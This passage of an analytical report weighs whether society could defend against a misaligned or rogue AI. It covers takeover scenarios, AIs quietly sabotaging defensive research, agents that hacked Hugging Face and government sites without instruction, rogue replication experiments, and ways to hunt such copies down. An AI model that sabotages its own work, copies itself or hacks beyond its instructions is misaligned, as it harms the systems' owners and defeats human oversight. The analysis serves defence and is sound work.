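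Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, thinks defences against engineered diseases could hold fairly well. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025) he criticises a scenario, published in April 2025, in which misaligned AI kills almost everyone with such diseases in 2030. He estimates that filters, ventilation and ultraviolet light could cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of four, instant infection tests by another factor of three, and modest ways of strengthening the immune system by another 1.5. Someone with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. The combined 18-fold reduction would bring that down to about one or less, and outbreaks would die out.

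These are rough guesses, and the measures would have to be in use almost everywhere. Suppose they cover 90 percent of the situations in which a disease spreads, and that without them each patient would infect 15 people. Each patient would still infect

15 × (0.1 + 0.9/18) = 2.25

others, and the epidemic would keep growing. Coverage would have to reach about 99 percent to stop it. For a disease whose patients would otherwise infect three people each, about 71 percent would be enough.

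A defending AI could watch for unfamiliar organisms, screen orders for synthetic DNA and design vaccines. It might do the analysis within hours, but people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute the vaccine. Buterin told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that he was impressed that scientists developed powerful COVID-19 vaccines within a year. But an outbreak that doubles every three days grows a thousandfold in a month. Measures already in place when an attack begins are therefore likely to matter more than anything an AI invents afterwards. An air filter, for example, works even against a disease nobody has identified, and people can use one without trusting an AI.

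### Physical infrastructure and weapons

A defending AI can protect power stations, data centres and factories by detecting an intruder and isolating the affected equipment within seconds, but repairs take much longer. If an attack destroys a large transformer, a factory still has to build a replacement and a crew has to install it, however quickly the AI reacts. Spare parts and manual controls that work without a network may therefore matter more than the AI's speed.

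Lanchester's arithmetic applies again when the two sides fight with weapons. If armies of robots fight in the open, the side with more factories can build more robots, and its advantage grows with the square of their number. This helps aligned AIs as long as they and their human allies control most of the world's industry. Kokotajlo (2025), who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, worries about the opposite case in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. In the scenario, misaligned AIs control rapidly growing robot industries in both the United States and China. He argues that a country like France might make its power grid impossible to hack and still lose the war.

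Buterin hopes that local security forces will stay independent of the leading AI. He thinks they may or may not, depending on whether governments all buy their AI systems from one supplier or choose locally developed and open-source ones. Lukas Finnveden, commenting on Kokotajlo's post, doubts that police AIs could compete with those of a national army. He suggests that the army could use AIs from several companies, but adds that they might all be misaligned.

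The scenario also forecasts mosquito-sized killer drones from 2029. Buterin admits that his biological defences wouldn't stop them, but he thinks they couldn't bring the sudden, complete victory the scenario describes. But Garfinkel and Dafoe's analysis suggests that larger swarms will help attackers at first, and that defenders will catch up only if they can fill the air around a target with their own drones.

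### Persuasion

Bengio and colleagues report that in experiments, AI-generated content can influence people as effectively as content written by humans. Even that level of persuasion is useful to an attacker, because an AI can write to millions of people at very little cost. The experiments don't show that an AI could talk anybody into anything. Corsi and colleagues write that fake videos are fairly easy to make, but their effects are hard to predict and counteract.

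Buterin's answer is to give people their own AIs, which would run on their devices and be loyal to them. A person facing a very persuasive AI would then have help from one only slightly less capable. This assistant could check a message before its owner read it, so speed wouldn't be a problem. Buterin cites Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone.

Trust is a harder problem, because when two AIs disagree and both sound convincing, listeners may be unable to tell which one is honest. Corsi and colleagues also point out that people with poor internet access or little technical knowledge may be unable to use AI for defence at all. Buterin accepts that protecting everyone would be very difficult in the short time the scenario allows. He suggests starting with the politicians, civil servants and company staff who make the most important decisions.

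Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that people will build such defences in time. In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, he asks where he can find an AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why nobody built one before it was needed. An attacker could also weaken the other defences by persuading people that there is no danger, because then they won't pay for air filters or spare transformers.

### The case for defensive technology

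Buterin calls his general approach d/acc, short for defensive acceleration. Its supporters want to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, without putting one government or company in control of everyone else. He says defence should mostly "armor the sheep" instead of trying to "hunt down all the wolves", because hunting the wolves would require universal surveillance, which a powerful AI could take over and use to attack.

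Vitalik Buterin makes the best case that defence can win in his reply to the AI 2027 scenario. He finds it inconsistent that the scenario's AIs have cured cancer and ageing by 2029, yet people's defences remain roughly where they were in 2025. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn the world's fields and forests into factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest can put filters and sensors in people's buildings.

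He makes a similar argument about software. Once very capable AIs are widely available, developers can use them to find the bugs in a program before releasing it. He expects some flaws to survive, because human intentions are complicated and because people won't bother to perfect unimportant programs, but he thinks neither problem has to affect the systems that keep people alive. As support, he cites a decline in bugs per thousand lines of code, but this is weak evidence because it comes from an AI-generated survey. His stronger argument is that if 100 million superintelligent copies working at 2,400 times human speed can't produce secure code, then superintelligence is less powerful than the scenario assumes.

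Buterin says that for all this to work, the leading AI must not control every local security force, be able to break into everyone's defences at once, or dominate the flow of information so completely that nobody wants to mount a defence.

The defences don't have to be perfect to deter an attack. Buterin argues that an AI in a powerful position would hesitate to attack if the attack would probably fail at least partly. Suppose an AI expects to get 90 percent of what it wants by waiting, and would get everything if an attack succeeded and nothing if it failed. It should attack only if its chance of success is above 90 percent. Partial defences are less likely to deter an AI that expects its developer to replace it next month, because it has little to lose and might attack with only a 5 percent chance of success.

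Buterin still wants to slow down the development of superintelligence, preferably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware, and he supports work on alignment. But he thinks relying on one dominant, supposedly aligned AI is dangerous, because if it turned out to be misaligned, nobody else would have the means to resist it.

Work on defensive technology has been modest so far. *d/acc* (2025) lists progress on open-source vaccines, growing recognition of the value of clean indoor air, and the success of Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add context to misleading posts. In 2024 the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First launched a programme for defensive technology, with an option to invest $250,000 in each company. By comparison, AI developers have announced investments of hundreds of billions of dollars in data centres.

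### Who would build the defences?

Kokotajlo agrees with much of this. He expects real events to be messier than his scenario, and accepts that defenders would have a better chance if AI developed more slowly. His main objection is that Buterin's argument needs the second-strongest AI to be aligned. In the scenario, nobody learns how to align the leading AIs until it is too late, so there is no loyal AI to install the filters or advise the politicians.

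Kokotajlo thinks a rival company with an aligned AI would probably still lose if it were six months behind the leader. He would be more hopeful if several companies were within three months of the leader, but he expects aligning an AI to set a careful company back by more than that. Buterin recognised the problem in his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, saying that accelerating growth would widen a small lead and that a sudden breakthrough could let one AI take everything.

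Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, considers a six-month delay acceptable because building the physical infrastructure for a takeover would take years. He thinks Buterin's argument should make people more hopeful about a world in which only one lab solves alignment, and more opposed to merging all the leading projects into one. His view of the delay seems right for contests that depend on factories and construction, where a small lead in intelligence takes time to turn into physical power. But six months could matter much more in cyberattacks and persuasion.

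A misaligned AI might also sabotage the defences it is supposed to build. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, points out that in the scenario AIs would develop all the defensive technology, and the best AIs are working together. If one invention would block their takeover, they could fail to produce it or produce a poor version. To check for this, Davidson suggests that the company ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and have human experts draw up their own list. If the experts' list included a great idea that the AI had left out, the company would have reason to be suspicious and could try to train the fault away.

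Kokotajlo doubts that this would settle anything, and uses OpenAI as an analogy. Outside experts could list ten reforms that would stop its leaders from gaining unaccountable power, and OpenAI might be carrying out none of them. Few people would treat that as proof of bad intentions, because experts disagree about which reforms are essential. An AI could likewise fund many impressive defensive projects and neglect only the ones that would stop it.

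Demski adds that a superintelligence would probably find a better method of attack than any people can think of, so showing that particular plans would fail is only mildly reassuring. Kokotajlo also questions whether protecting potential victims can replace catching attackers. He says societies deal with murder by catching murderers because they can't give everyone body armour. He thinks people could perhaps tolerate some misaligned AIs, as long as the most powerful ones are aligned.

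Sabotage is least worrying for defences that people build now. They can use ordinary engineering to install air filters, stockpile spare parts and fit manual controls before any AI is capable enough to undermine the work, and they can test the results themselves. These measures help even if no developer ever produces an aligned AI. But they offer little protection against an AI that governments have already put in charge of their armies.

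## What AI attackers and AI defenders have shown in cybersecurity

Computer security is the one field where AIs already work for both attackers and defenders. Most of the attackers are people using obedient AIs, so the record mainly provides evidence about the third condition, whether defence is affordable, and very little about whether defending AIs would stay loyal. According to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026), humans chose the targets and oversaw the attacks in the campaigns investigators have documented so far. One exception is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, which nobody ordered.

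Human attackers also have familiar aims, mostly money, secrets or disruption, and their victims usually recover. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects AI to make these attackers faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). A rogue AI might want computing power and a place to hide, and it could wait for months before doing anything that a victim would notice. If defenders can't stop criminals who use AI tools, they probably couldn't stop a capable rogue AI either, but success against criminals would be much weaker evidence that they could stop a rogue AI.

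### How each side works

A defender's work has four steps. Someone has to find a flaw in a program, then confirm that it is real, usually by producing an input that makes the program fail. A programmer then writes a patch that removes the flaw without breaking anything else, and everyone who runs the program has to install it. AI speeds up the first three steps, partly because a computer can check much of the work automatically. Installation depends on the people who run the machines, who may need to test the patch, wait for a quiet weekend or get a manager's permission.

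An attacker finds a way in, uses it, and spreads to the systems that matter. AI lets attackers try many targets at once and recover quickly from failures. Unlike defenders, attackers don't have to write fixes, and they don't need to find a new flaw if their victims have left an old one open.

Speeding up only some of the defender's steps has a limited effect. Suppose that finding, confirming and fixing a flaw takes 75 days and installing the fix takes another 30. If AI makes the first three steps ten times as fast, the total falls from 105 days to 37.5, so the whole process is less than three times as fast. Installation then takes 80 percent of the time.

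### The race to install a fix

Publishing a fix also reveals to attackers that a flaw exists, and they then race to exploit it before people install the fix. If the number of unprotected machines halves every h days and attackers need t days after publication to prepare, the share still unprotected when the attack begins is 0.5^(t/h).

| Attackers are ready after | Unprotected share halves every 30 days | Every 7 days | Every day |
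|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 50% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 7 days | 85% | 50% | 0.8% |
| 1 day | 98% | 91% | 50% |

If AI cuts the attackers' preparation from 30 days to one, defenders who install the fix at the same rate as before will have 91 percent of their machines unprotected when the attack comes, instead of 5 percent. To get back to 5 percent, they would have to halve the unprotected share every five or six hours.

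KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now gives advice consistent with this arithmetic: install fixes within hours and connect fewer systems to the internet. Connecting fewer systems helps even when organisations can't install fixes that quickly, because an outsider can't easily reach a machine that isn't online.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

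The best-documented test of AI defenders is a contest that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. It used real open-source software of the kind that hospitals and energy companies depend on, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper on the winning system. An earlier DARPA contest for automated defenders, from 2014 to 2016, used simplified programs on an artificial computer system.

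*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analysed the code and results of all seven finalists, selected from 42 entrants. In the August 2025 final, their systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. Teams could not interact with their systems once they were running, according to *PatchIsland* (2026). Each team had $85,000 to spend on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The 48 scored tasks contained 63 flaws, most of which the organisers had written so that the models couldn't recall them from training. A correct fix earned up to six points and a demonstration that a flaw was real earned up to two. Late answers earned less, and the organisers penalised teams that submitted many wrong ones.

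Zhang and colleagues compared the finalists with fuzzing, an older method that feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs until something breaks. Under good conditions, fuzzing alone found 34 of the 63 flaws. Together, the finalists found 22 of the 29 it missed. Fifteen of those 22 were in tasks where the system had to judge whether a recent change to a program was safe. This is encouraging for defenders, because developers can run such a check before releasing new code.

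Two general AI repair tools, tested separately in the laboratory, could correctly fix 36 of the 63 flaws between them. The finalists fixed 43, including 16 that neither tool could fix. Seven of the flaws that nobody fixed were in Java programs, and four of those seven were endless loops, which give a repair system few clues about where the fault lies.

Reliability mattered as much as skill. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, against 219.4 for the runner-up, and most of the differences in score came from systems that stopped working. One task needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably crashed two of the strongest competitors. A defending AI that performs well in a demonstration may still fail on the untidy systems it has to protect.

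More worryingly, even among the more accurate teams, 16 to 21 percent of the fixes could be wrong in ways that automatic checks did not catch. For the two general tools, the figure was 38 to 46 percent. One kind of bad fix stopped an endless loop by limiting the number of repetitions, without removing its cause. Another prevented a crash but put the wrong colours at the edges of images. Producing the fixes cost $222 in model fees for one tool and $120 for the other, but human experts needed a full working week per tool to check them.

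The finalists also found 25 real, previously unknown flaws in ten open-source projects and fixed 12. An attacker with the same systems could have used all 25. DARPA required the finalists to publish their systems, so attackers can study them too.

No attacker tried to interfere during the contest, and the planted flaws could not change to avoid detection. The contest ended once a fix was written, so it did not test installation. It used 2025 models, and current ones would almost certainly find and fix more flaws. But better models alone would not remove the delays that come after a fix is written.

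### Repairing the world's software

By autumn 2026, software makers were finding and fixing far more flaws than before. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in November that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand in a month, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Horne credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. His totals don't separate flaws found by AI from those found by people, or serious flaws from trivial ones, and they don't show how many machines have received the fixes.

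The surge creates work for everyone who uses the software. In The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*, the NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, tells organisations to prepare for a flood of urgent updates. Suppose a hospital can test and install 50 updates a month, but 100 arrive. After six months, it has 300 public fixes that it hasn't installed. The software has become safer, but the hospital may be in more danger than before, because attackers can learn about the flaws from the fixes.

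Developers can give defenders the strongest models first, in the spirit of OpenAI's October blueprint. They can also release one model in two forms, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, and reserve the less restricted form for vetted users. The British government plans a programme called Cyber Shield, in which AI agents would find and repair weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026) reports on an open letter with more than 100 signatories, which warns that hospitals and companies could soon be at risk.

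The value of a head start again depends on how quickly fixes are installed. Suppose defenders get a model 90 days before attackers have anything similar, and need 30 days to find and fix the flaws it can discover. That leaves 60 days to install the fixes. If the share of machines without the fixes halves every week, less than 0.3 percent remain unprotected when the attackers catch up, compared with a quarter if it halves every 30 days. A 90-day head start does very little for the owner of a medical scanner that gets one update a year.

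Early access also protects some organizations better than others. A large bank can start using a new model within days, while a small clinic may have nobody who could use it. Developers also have to decide who counts as a defender, because someone given access to find and fix flaws in a program could instead use them in an attack.

Giving defenders a head start with the strongest model makes most sense when the danger comes from misuse. If the model is itself misaligned, the head start lets it into the defenders' networks first.

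### The attacks of autumn 2026

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September 2026 that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates for months, while nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. In November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It blamed tools that let AI agents carry out most of an intrusion, cheap and capable open models, and the illegal resale of access to other models.

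According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC said that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses. The tools gave attackers no ability that a typical attacker would otherwise lack, and good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The activity was also easy to detect. If the agency is right, defending against current AI attackers is practical, and much of that defence doesn't require a trustworthy AI.

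The article gives no number of attacks, so the size of the rise is unclear. The NCSC can also judge only the attacks that somebody noticed, which are likely to be the easiest to detect, and it warns that future tools may be stealthier. Organisations that could have prevented an attack with good practice often hadn't done so, sometimes after years of advice, so a defence that relies on everyone following instructions is weaker in practice than in theory.

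The assessment may also describe attackers who are not using the best AI. A week later, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) urged all organisations to reconsider their risks. KBY Technologies reports that two models had already solved the hardest hacking exercise AISI has built, without the help of any planted flaw. An exercise has no alert security team with a business to protect, so this doesn't prove that the models could defeat a well-run company. But it suggests that attackers will be able to do more than exploit old mistakes once models this capable are widely available.

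Japan has published the most detailed figures. Companies there must report leaks of personal information within three to five days of discovering them. The national regulator received 303 reports of unauthorised access in all of September, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026), and 830 in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate rose about fivefold, from 10 to 52. There were 1,256 reports in the whole of the previous financial year.

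A change that large in one month is unlikely to be chance, but its cause is uncertain. Nippon.com says only that many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. One attack on a cloud provider can lead to reports from many of its customers, so 830 reports could come from far fewer attacks. Companies report a breach when they discover it, so some of the breaches may have begun months earlier. The figures are preliminary and leave out financial and telecommunications firms, so the true total could be higher. The regulator counts only breaches, not failed attacks, so its figures can't show whether defences got worse or attackers tried more often.

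The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) issued a warning on 5 December 2026 titled *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). The bureau calls AI "super intelligence" because of an executive order, as Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. The FBI says that attackers have used AI since at least October against organisations around the world, including governments and police forces. It names no victims and announces no arrests. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said that week that it had responded to "numerous" such incidents, but it gave no count and did not separate attempts from successful break-ins.

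The Hacker News reports that the security company CrowdStrike linked an October campaign to a China-based group that targeted more than 200 organisations and planted malware in nine. Over 95 percent of the targets avoided infection. But if AI allowed the same group to try 2,000 targets with the same rate of success, it would have about 90 victims without becoming more skilful.

Both that campaign and much of the FBI's warning involve ARTEX, an open-source program for testing an organisation's security. Attackers caught up with legitimate users by adopting it within weeks of its release in July, whereas LeCun argues that openness keeps good users ahead of bad ones. The code-hosting site GitHub no longer carried ARTEX after 8 October, but copies kept spreading. By late November, researchers had counted 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet, 7,596 of which had first appeared after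 the removal. Some belong to legitimate testers rather than attackers, but the spread shows that withdrawing an open tool achieves little once people have copied it.

### Why defenders can't simply automate

Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, thinks AI will help attackers more than defenders for now. An attacker's AI gets a clear signal when it succeeds, because it is either inside the system or not. A defender's AI often can't tell whether it has stopped an attack, or whether there was one. It also works on live systems, where a mistake can do the same damage as an attack. Martin reports that company directors may see little difference between a bad fix that shuts down their business and an attack that does. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it.

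False alarms make attacks hard to stop. Suppose a company's systems record a million actions a day, of which ten belong to an attack. A detector catches nine of those ten and wrongly flags one in every thousand legitimate actions. It raises about 1,000 false alarms a day along with nine correct ones. If it blocks everything it flags, it will interrupt the company's work about a thousand times a day. If people check every alarm first, the attack may be over before they get to the correct ones.

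Attackers already move fast enough to make this delay dangerous. Microsoft described a campaign in which a group aligned with the Chinese state used AI agents to try to enter more than 2,250 customer cloud environments. In several cases, the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation, so a security team that began responding the next morning would be too late to prevent it.

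The FBI therefore recommends automating some protective steps, such as cutting off a compromised account or isolating a machine, and having people review them afterwards. This seems compatible with Chismon's caution if the automatic steps are small and easy to undo. The criteria in the NCSC's own framework are how far an action reaches, how much harm it could do, how critical the system is, how predictable the result is and whether people can reverse it. Suspending one employee's account for an hour meets these criteria far more easily than disconnecting a hospital's network.

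To guard against prompt injection, the FBI also advises against letting an AI that reads outside material, such as emails or invoices, change records or settings without human approval. That rule is hard to apply to a defending AI, which must be able to act on what it reads. One answer is to have a simple program with fixed rules take the emergency steps, while the more capable AI advises the people who decide everything else. But this gives up some of the flexibility that makes a capable defender useful.

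### Who gains in the transition, and who gains later

Defenders have several lasting advantages. They can inspect all of their own systems, while an attacker usually sees only the outside. They can test a program before anyone else gets it, and the finalists' AIs in DARPA's contest did especially well at this. They can also rewrite old software to eliminate a whole class of mistakes. In one program in the contest, the same mistake appeared in five places in one long function, and some of the AI systems recognised the pattern and corrected every case. Futurescot reports that the NCSC hopes attacking and defending agents will eventually work together, with "red" agents searching for weaknesses and "blue" ones repairing them and containing intruders.

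These advantages are greatest for a developer that maintains its own code. A town council mostly runs other people's software, some of it so old that nobody issues fixes any more. Much of the trouble in autumn 2026 also had causes other than undiscovered flaws. The NCSC gives the example of a forgotten digital key, which might once have gone unnoticed for years but which an AI can now find in minutes. Fixing flaws in software such as the Linux kernel doesn't remove that key. Defending AIs could search for such mistakes too, but somebody has to give them access to every neglected system in an organisation, and many organisations don't know what they own.

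Attackers need no permission to adopt a new tool and lose little when it fails. The Northern Ireland Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity* therefore predicts that AI will make attacks easier and faster in the near term and strengthen defences later. Chismon says that making automatic defence safe enough for wide use is still an unsolved problem, and that organisations shouldn't wait for a solution.

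The evidence so far supports this view of the transition. AI has made finding and fixing vulnerabilities much cheaper, and the remaining delays come from testing and installing the fixes and from neglected equipment. More defending AIs will shorten those delays only if people trust them to make changes, and current models haven't earned that trust. The long-run case for defenders is good, but it rests more on reasoning than on results, and it is much stronger for well-maintained software than for neglected systems. Those systems may still give a rogue AI enough places to run. If defenders secured 99 percent of ten million servers, 100,000 would remain vulnerable, and the AI might need only a few.

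## Finding and removing a rogue AI within the law

To remove a rogue AI from the servers it is running on, defenders must notice that something is wrong, establish that an AI is responsible rather than a state or a criminal gang, locate the copies, shut them down and confirm that none remain. The rogue AI can break any law that gets in its way, but an aligned AI defending against it generally has to obey the law and often has to wait for a person to decide.

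### Noticing it

Hugging Face quickly noticed the July 2026 break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that an autonomous AI agent system carried out the whole intrusion, and that the company detected and analysed it largely with AI of its own. Even so, the agents gained administrator rights over several of the company's computer clusters in under 13 hours, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

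OpenAI took longer to realise that the agents were its own. On 16 July it contacted Hugging Face with a question about the attack, apparently unaware that it was responsible. Three days later it found signs of an attack on its own systems. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials it had found in its investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. OpenAI understood only then that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

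Other cases took months to become public. Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026) quotes a September New York Times report on at least four more incidents, in which OpenAI's AI hacked or tried to break into government and university websites without being instructed to.

A rogue AI might also start inside its developer's own data centres. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents in use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but couldn't make it highly robust against security measures. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

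All known incidents involved agents that attacked something. An AI that rented a server with stolen money and then did nothing unusual would be much harder to notice.

### Working out who is responsible

Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it, but not whose agent it was. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that five days passed between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's announcement. The delay did not stop Hugging Face from expelling the intruder, because a company can defend its own machines without knowing who is attacking them. Identifying the attacker matters more when defenders want to act on somebody else's machines or against another country.

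An AI's behaviour may not reveal whether a person is directing it. *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a malicious agent that looked for exposed language models to hijack and recruited other agents to mine cryptocurrency. Criminals have long used other people's computers in this way, but a rogue AI that needed money might do the same.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a study from the American research organisation RAND, examines what a government might do when it cannot tell who is attacking. It describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, held over two months from spring 2025. Players took the roles of the US National Security Council's Principals Committee, which brings together the heads of the main departments, and had to advise the president on how to respond. The four groups had 50 players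 in total: seven current or former senior officials, ten current or former government staff, and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

In the first turn, the players learned that a huge cyberattack had struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries reported similar attacks. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

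The players' preferred response in the first turn depended on whom they suspected. If China had launched the attack, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt further Chinese action, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks and stop the AI spreading. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, so acting on a wrong guess would rule out the response the players actually needed.

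Smith and colleagues' exercise shows how informed people reason about such a crisis, but not how one would unfold. Many players thought an effective response to the rogue AI might be nearly impossible, but the scenario assumed that its agents were already almost everywhere. The finding about attribution does not depend on that assumption. It also suggests that a rogue AI could leave false evidence pointing to China or the United States, so that the two countries best placed to shut down its data centres might confront each other instead.

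The players found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible for the attack. The government could strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and prepare to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. The players also wanted a way to capture and study AI agents quickly. They noted that most of the necessary experts work for private companies, and that the government would depend on network owners to learn what the AI was doing.

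Companies do not always share much about security incidents. In late July, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted the 23-page account from Hugging Face, the victim, with the seven bullet points from OpenAI, the developer.

### Locating the copies

In 2024, METR introduced "rogue replication" as a distinct threat, in which AI agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. To survive at large, such an AI has to obtain computing power and its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), install the weights on new machines and keep them running. Each step can leave traces, such as an unexplained bill, a very large file transfer or a specialised chip that is busy when its owner thinks it is idle.

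Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested whether current models can do most of this. They told an agent to break into a vulnerable server and install a working copy of a model there, along with the software that lets it act. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 percent of the runs it did not refuse, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81 percent. Outsiders have no access to Claude's weights, so both models had to copy those of Qwen, which anyone can download. Qwen models copying themselves succeeded in up to 33 percent of attempts.

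The researchers also set up a chain of four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave one Qwen model a single prompt on the first machine. It broke into the second and installed a copy of itself, which attacked the third, and so on. The three jumps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened.

Air and colleagues made the break-ins easy. Each target had one simple flaw and no other defences, and the researchers had given it a suitable chip. The models were also following instructions, so the experiment measures ability, not whether an AI would try this on its own.

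A rogue AI needs suitable chips to run, which helps defenders. The smaller Qwen models ran on one data-centre chip and the largest needed two, while most neglected office servers have none. If 100,000 servers remain vulnerable, a rogue AI can pass through them or store files on them, but it can run on only a small fraction. The owners of large groups of chips are also easier to identify than the owners of old servers. A model like Claude would also first have to steal its own weights from its developer.

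An AI that runs on an open model can download its own weights. In some of Air and colleagues' runs, the agent decided to download the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the machine it was on. Finding those weights on a computer is therefore weak evidence of a rogue AI, since thousands of people may have downloaded them lawfully. Defenders would have to look for copies that are acting on rogue aims. If training had put those aims into the weights, every lawful copy might also be dangerous.

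### Removing them

The simplest way to remove a copy of a rogue AI is to ask the owner of the machine it runs on to shut it down and erase it. This works well for a handful of copies in known places. In a RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers a far worse case, in which a rogue AI has spread around the world, or is about to, and threatens humanity. He examines three measures the United States might be able to take alone, at short notice and with global effect: using specialised AI to hunt down the rogue AI, shutting down the internet, and damaging electronics with nuclear explosions in space.

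Vermeer describes two kinds of specialised AI. The first, "digital vermin", would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up computing power that the rogue AI needs. They resemble programs that secretly mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers, except that their calculations would be useless. They would need to be good at hacking and able to modify themselves to suit new machines. He thinks they should ideally have a kill switch so that people could remove them after the crisis, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it.

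Even if the vermin succeeded, they would leave the rogue AI's files in place and take computing power from everyone else too. If vermin filled a hospital's servers, the hospital could not use those servers to treat patients. Without a kill switch, people might defeat the rogue AI and then face self-modifying vermin they had designed to resist removal.

"Hunter-killer" AI would go further, breaking into the machines running the rogue AI and deleting it. It would have to be good at hacking, strong enough to defeat an opponent that adapts, and either under human control or aligned. Vermeer suspects that nobody could meet the last two requirements together. Restrictions that keep a hunter-killer under control could make it too slow or predictable to win, while one as independent as the rogue might become a second rogue. This is a particularly dangerous case of van Merwijk's symmetry thesis, because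 people would deliberately release the defender onto the world's computers.

The hunter-killer's one big advantage is that governments could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI has to gather computing power from scattered machines whose owners are trying to keep it out. Vermeer thinks this might make up for the restrictions on the hunter-killer, if ability depends mainly on computing power.

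Even a low error rate would do a lot of damage at this scale. Suppose a hunter-killer inspects ten million servers, of which 10,000 hold a copy of the rogue AI. If it mistakes one clean server in a thousand for an infected one, it will wipe about 10,000 clean servers, roughly as many as are infected.

Vermeer finds the other two options less promising. An internet shutdown could slow the AI's spread and stop its copies from coordinating, but it would also disrupt finance, hospitals and public safety. One method is to switch off the root servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of their twelve operators are based in the United States. Most lookups would fail after about a day, but a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Another method, cutting the main cables and exchange points, would disrupt most traffic but not stop all of it. Neither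 method would remove the AI, and people would have to organise its removal without the internet.

A nuclear explosion high above the Earth creates an electromagnetic pulse that can destroy electronics. Vermeer estimates that exposing a tenth of the world's land to a strong pulse would take about 150 explosions. The walls of a data centre might protect the AI's chips while the surrounding power grids failed. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the operation for an attack and retaliate.

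Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has spread worldwide. He thinks specialised AI is more likely to work than the other measures, but calls it highly speculative. He suggests starting with specialised AI, then adding an internet shutdown, and keeping the electromagnetic pulse as a last resort. But a shutdown could also block a hunter-killer AI, which needs a network to reach its targets.

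His paper deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to one data centre. These are far cheaper and safer, but they work only while the AI is in a few places, so finding the AI early becomes much more important.

### Confirming that none remain

Defenders can only infer that no copies exist from searches that find nothing. Suppose they think there is a 50 percent chance that a copy has survived, and their search would find a surviving copy 90 percent of the time. After one search finds nothing, that chance falls to about 9 percent. After three such searches it falls to 0.1 percent, but only if the searches use methods that miss different things. A weights file on a disconnected disk uses no computing power and sends no messages, so a search for suspicious activity will miss it every time.

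A stored copy can't do anything until someone or something runs it. Defenders might therefore settle for making it hard for any surviving copy to grow, by monitoring the chips it would need and fixing the flaws it used before. This containment has to continue indefinitely.

### What the law lets a defender do

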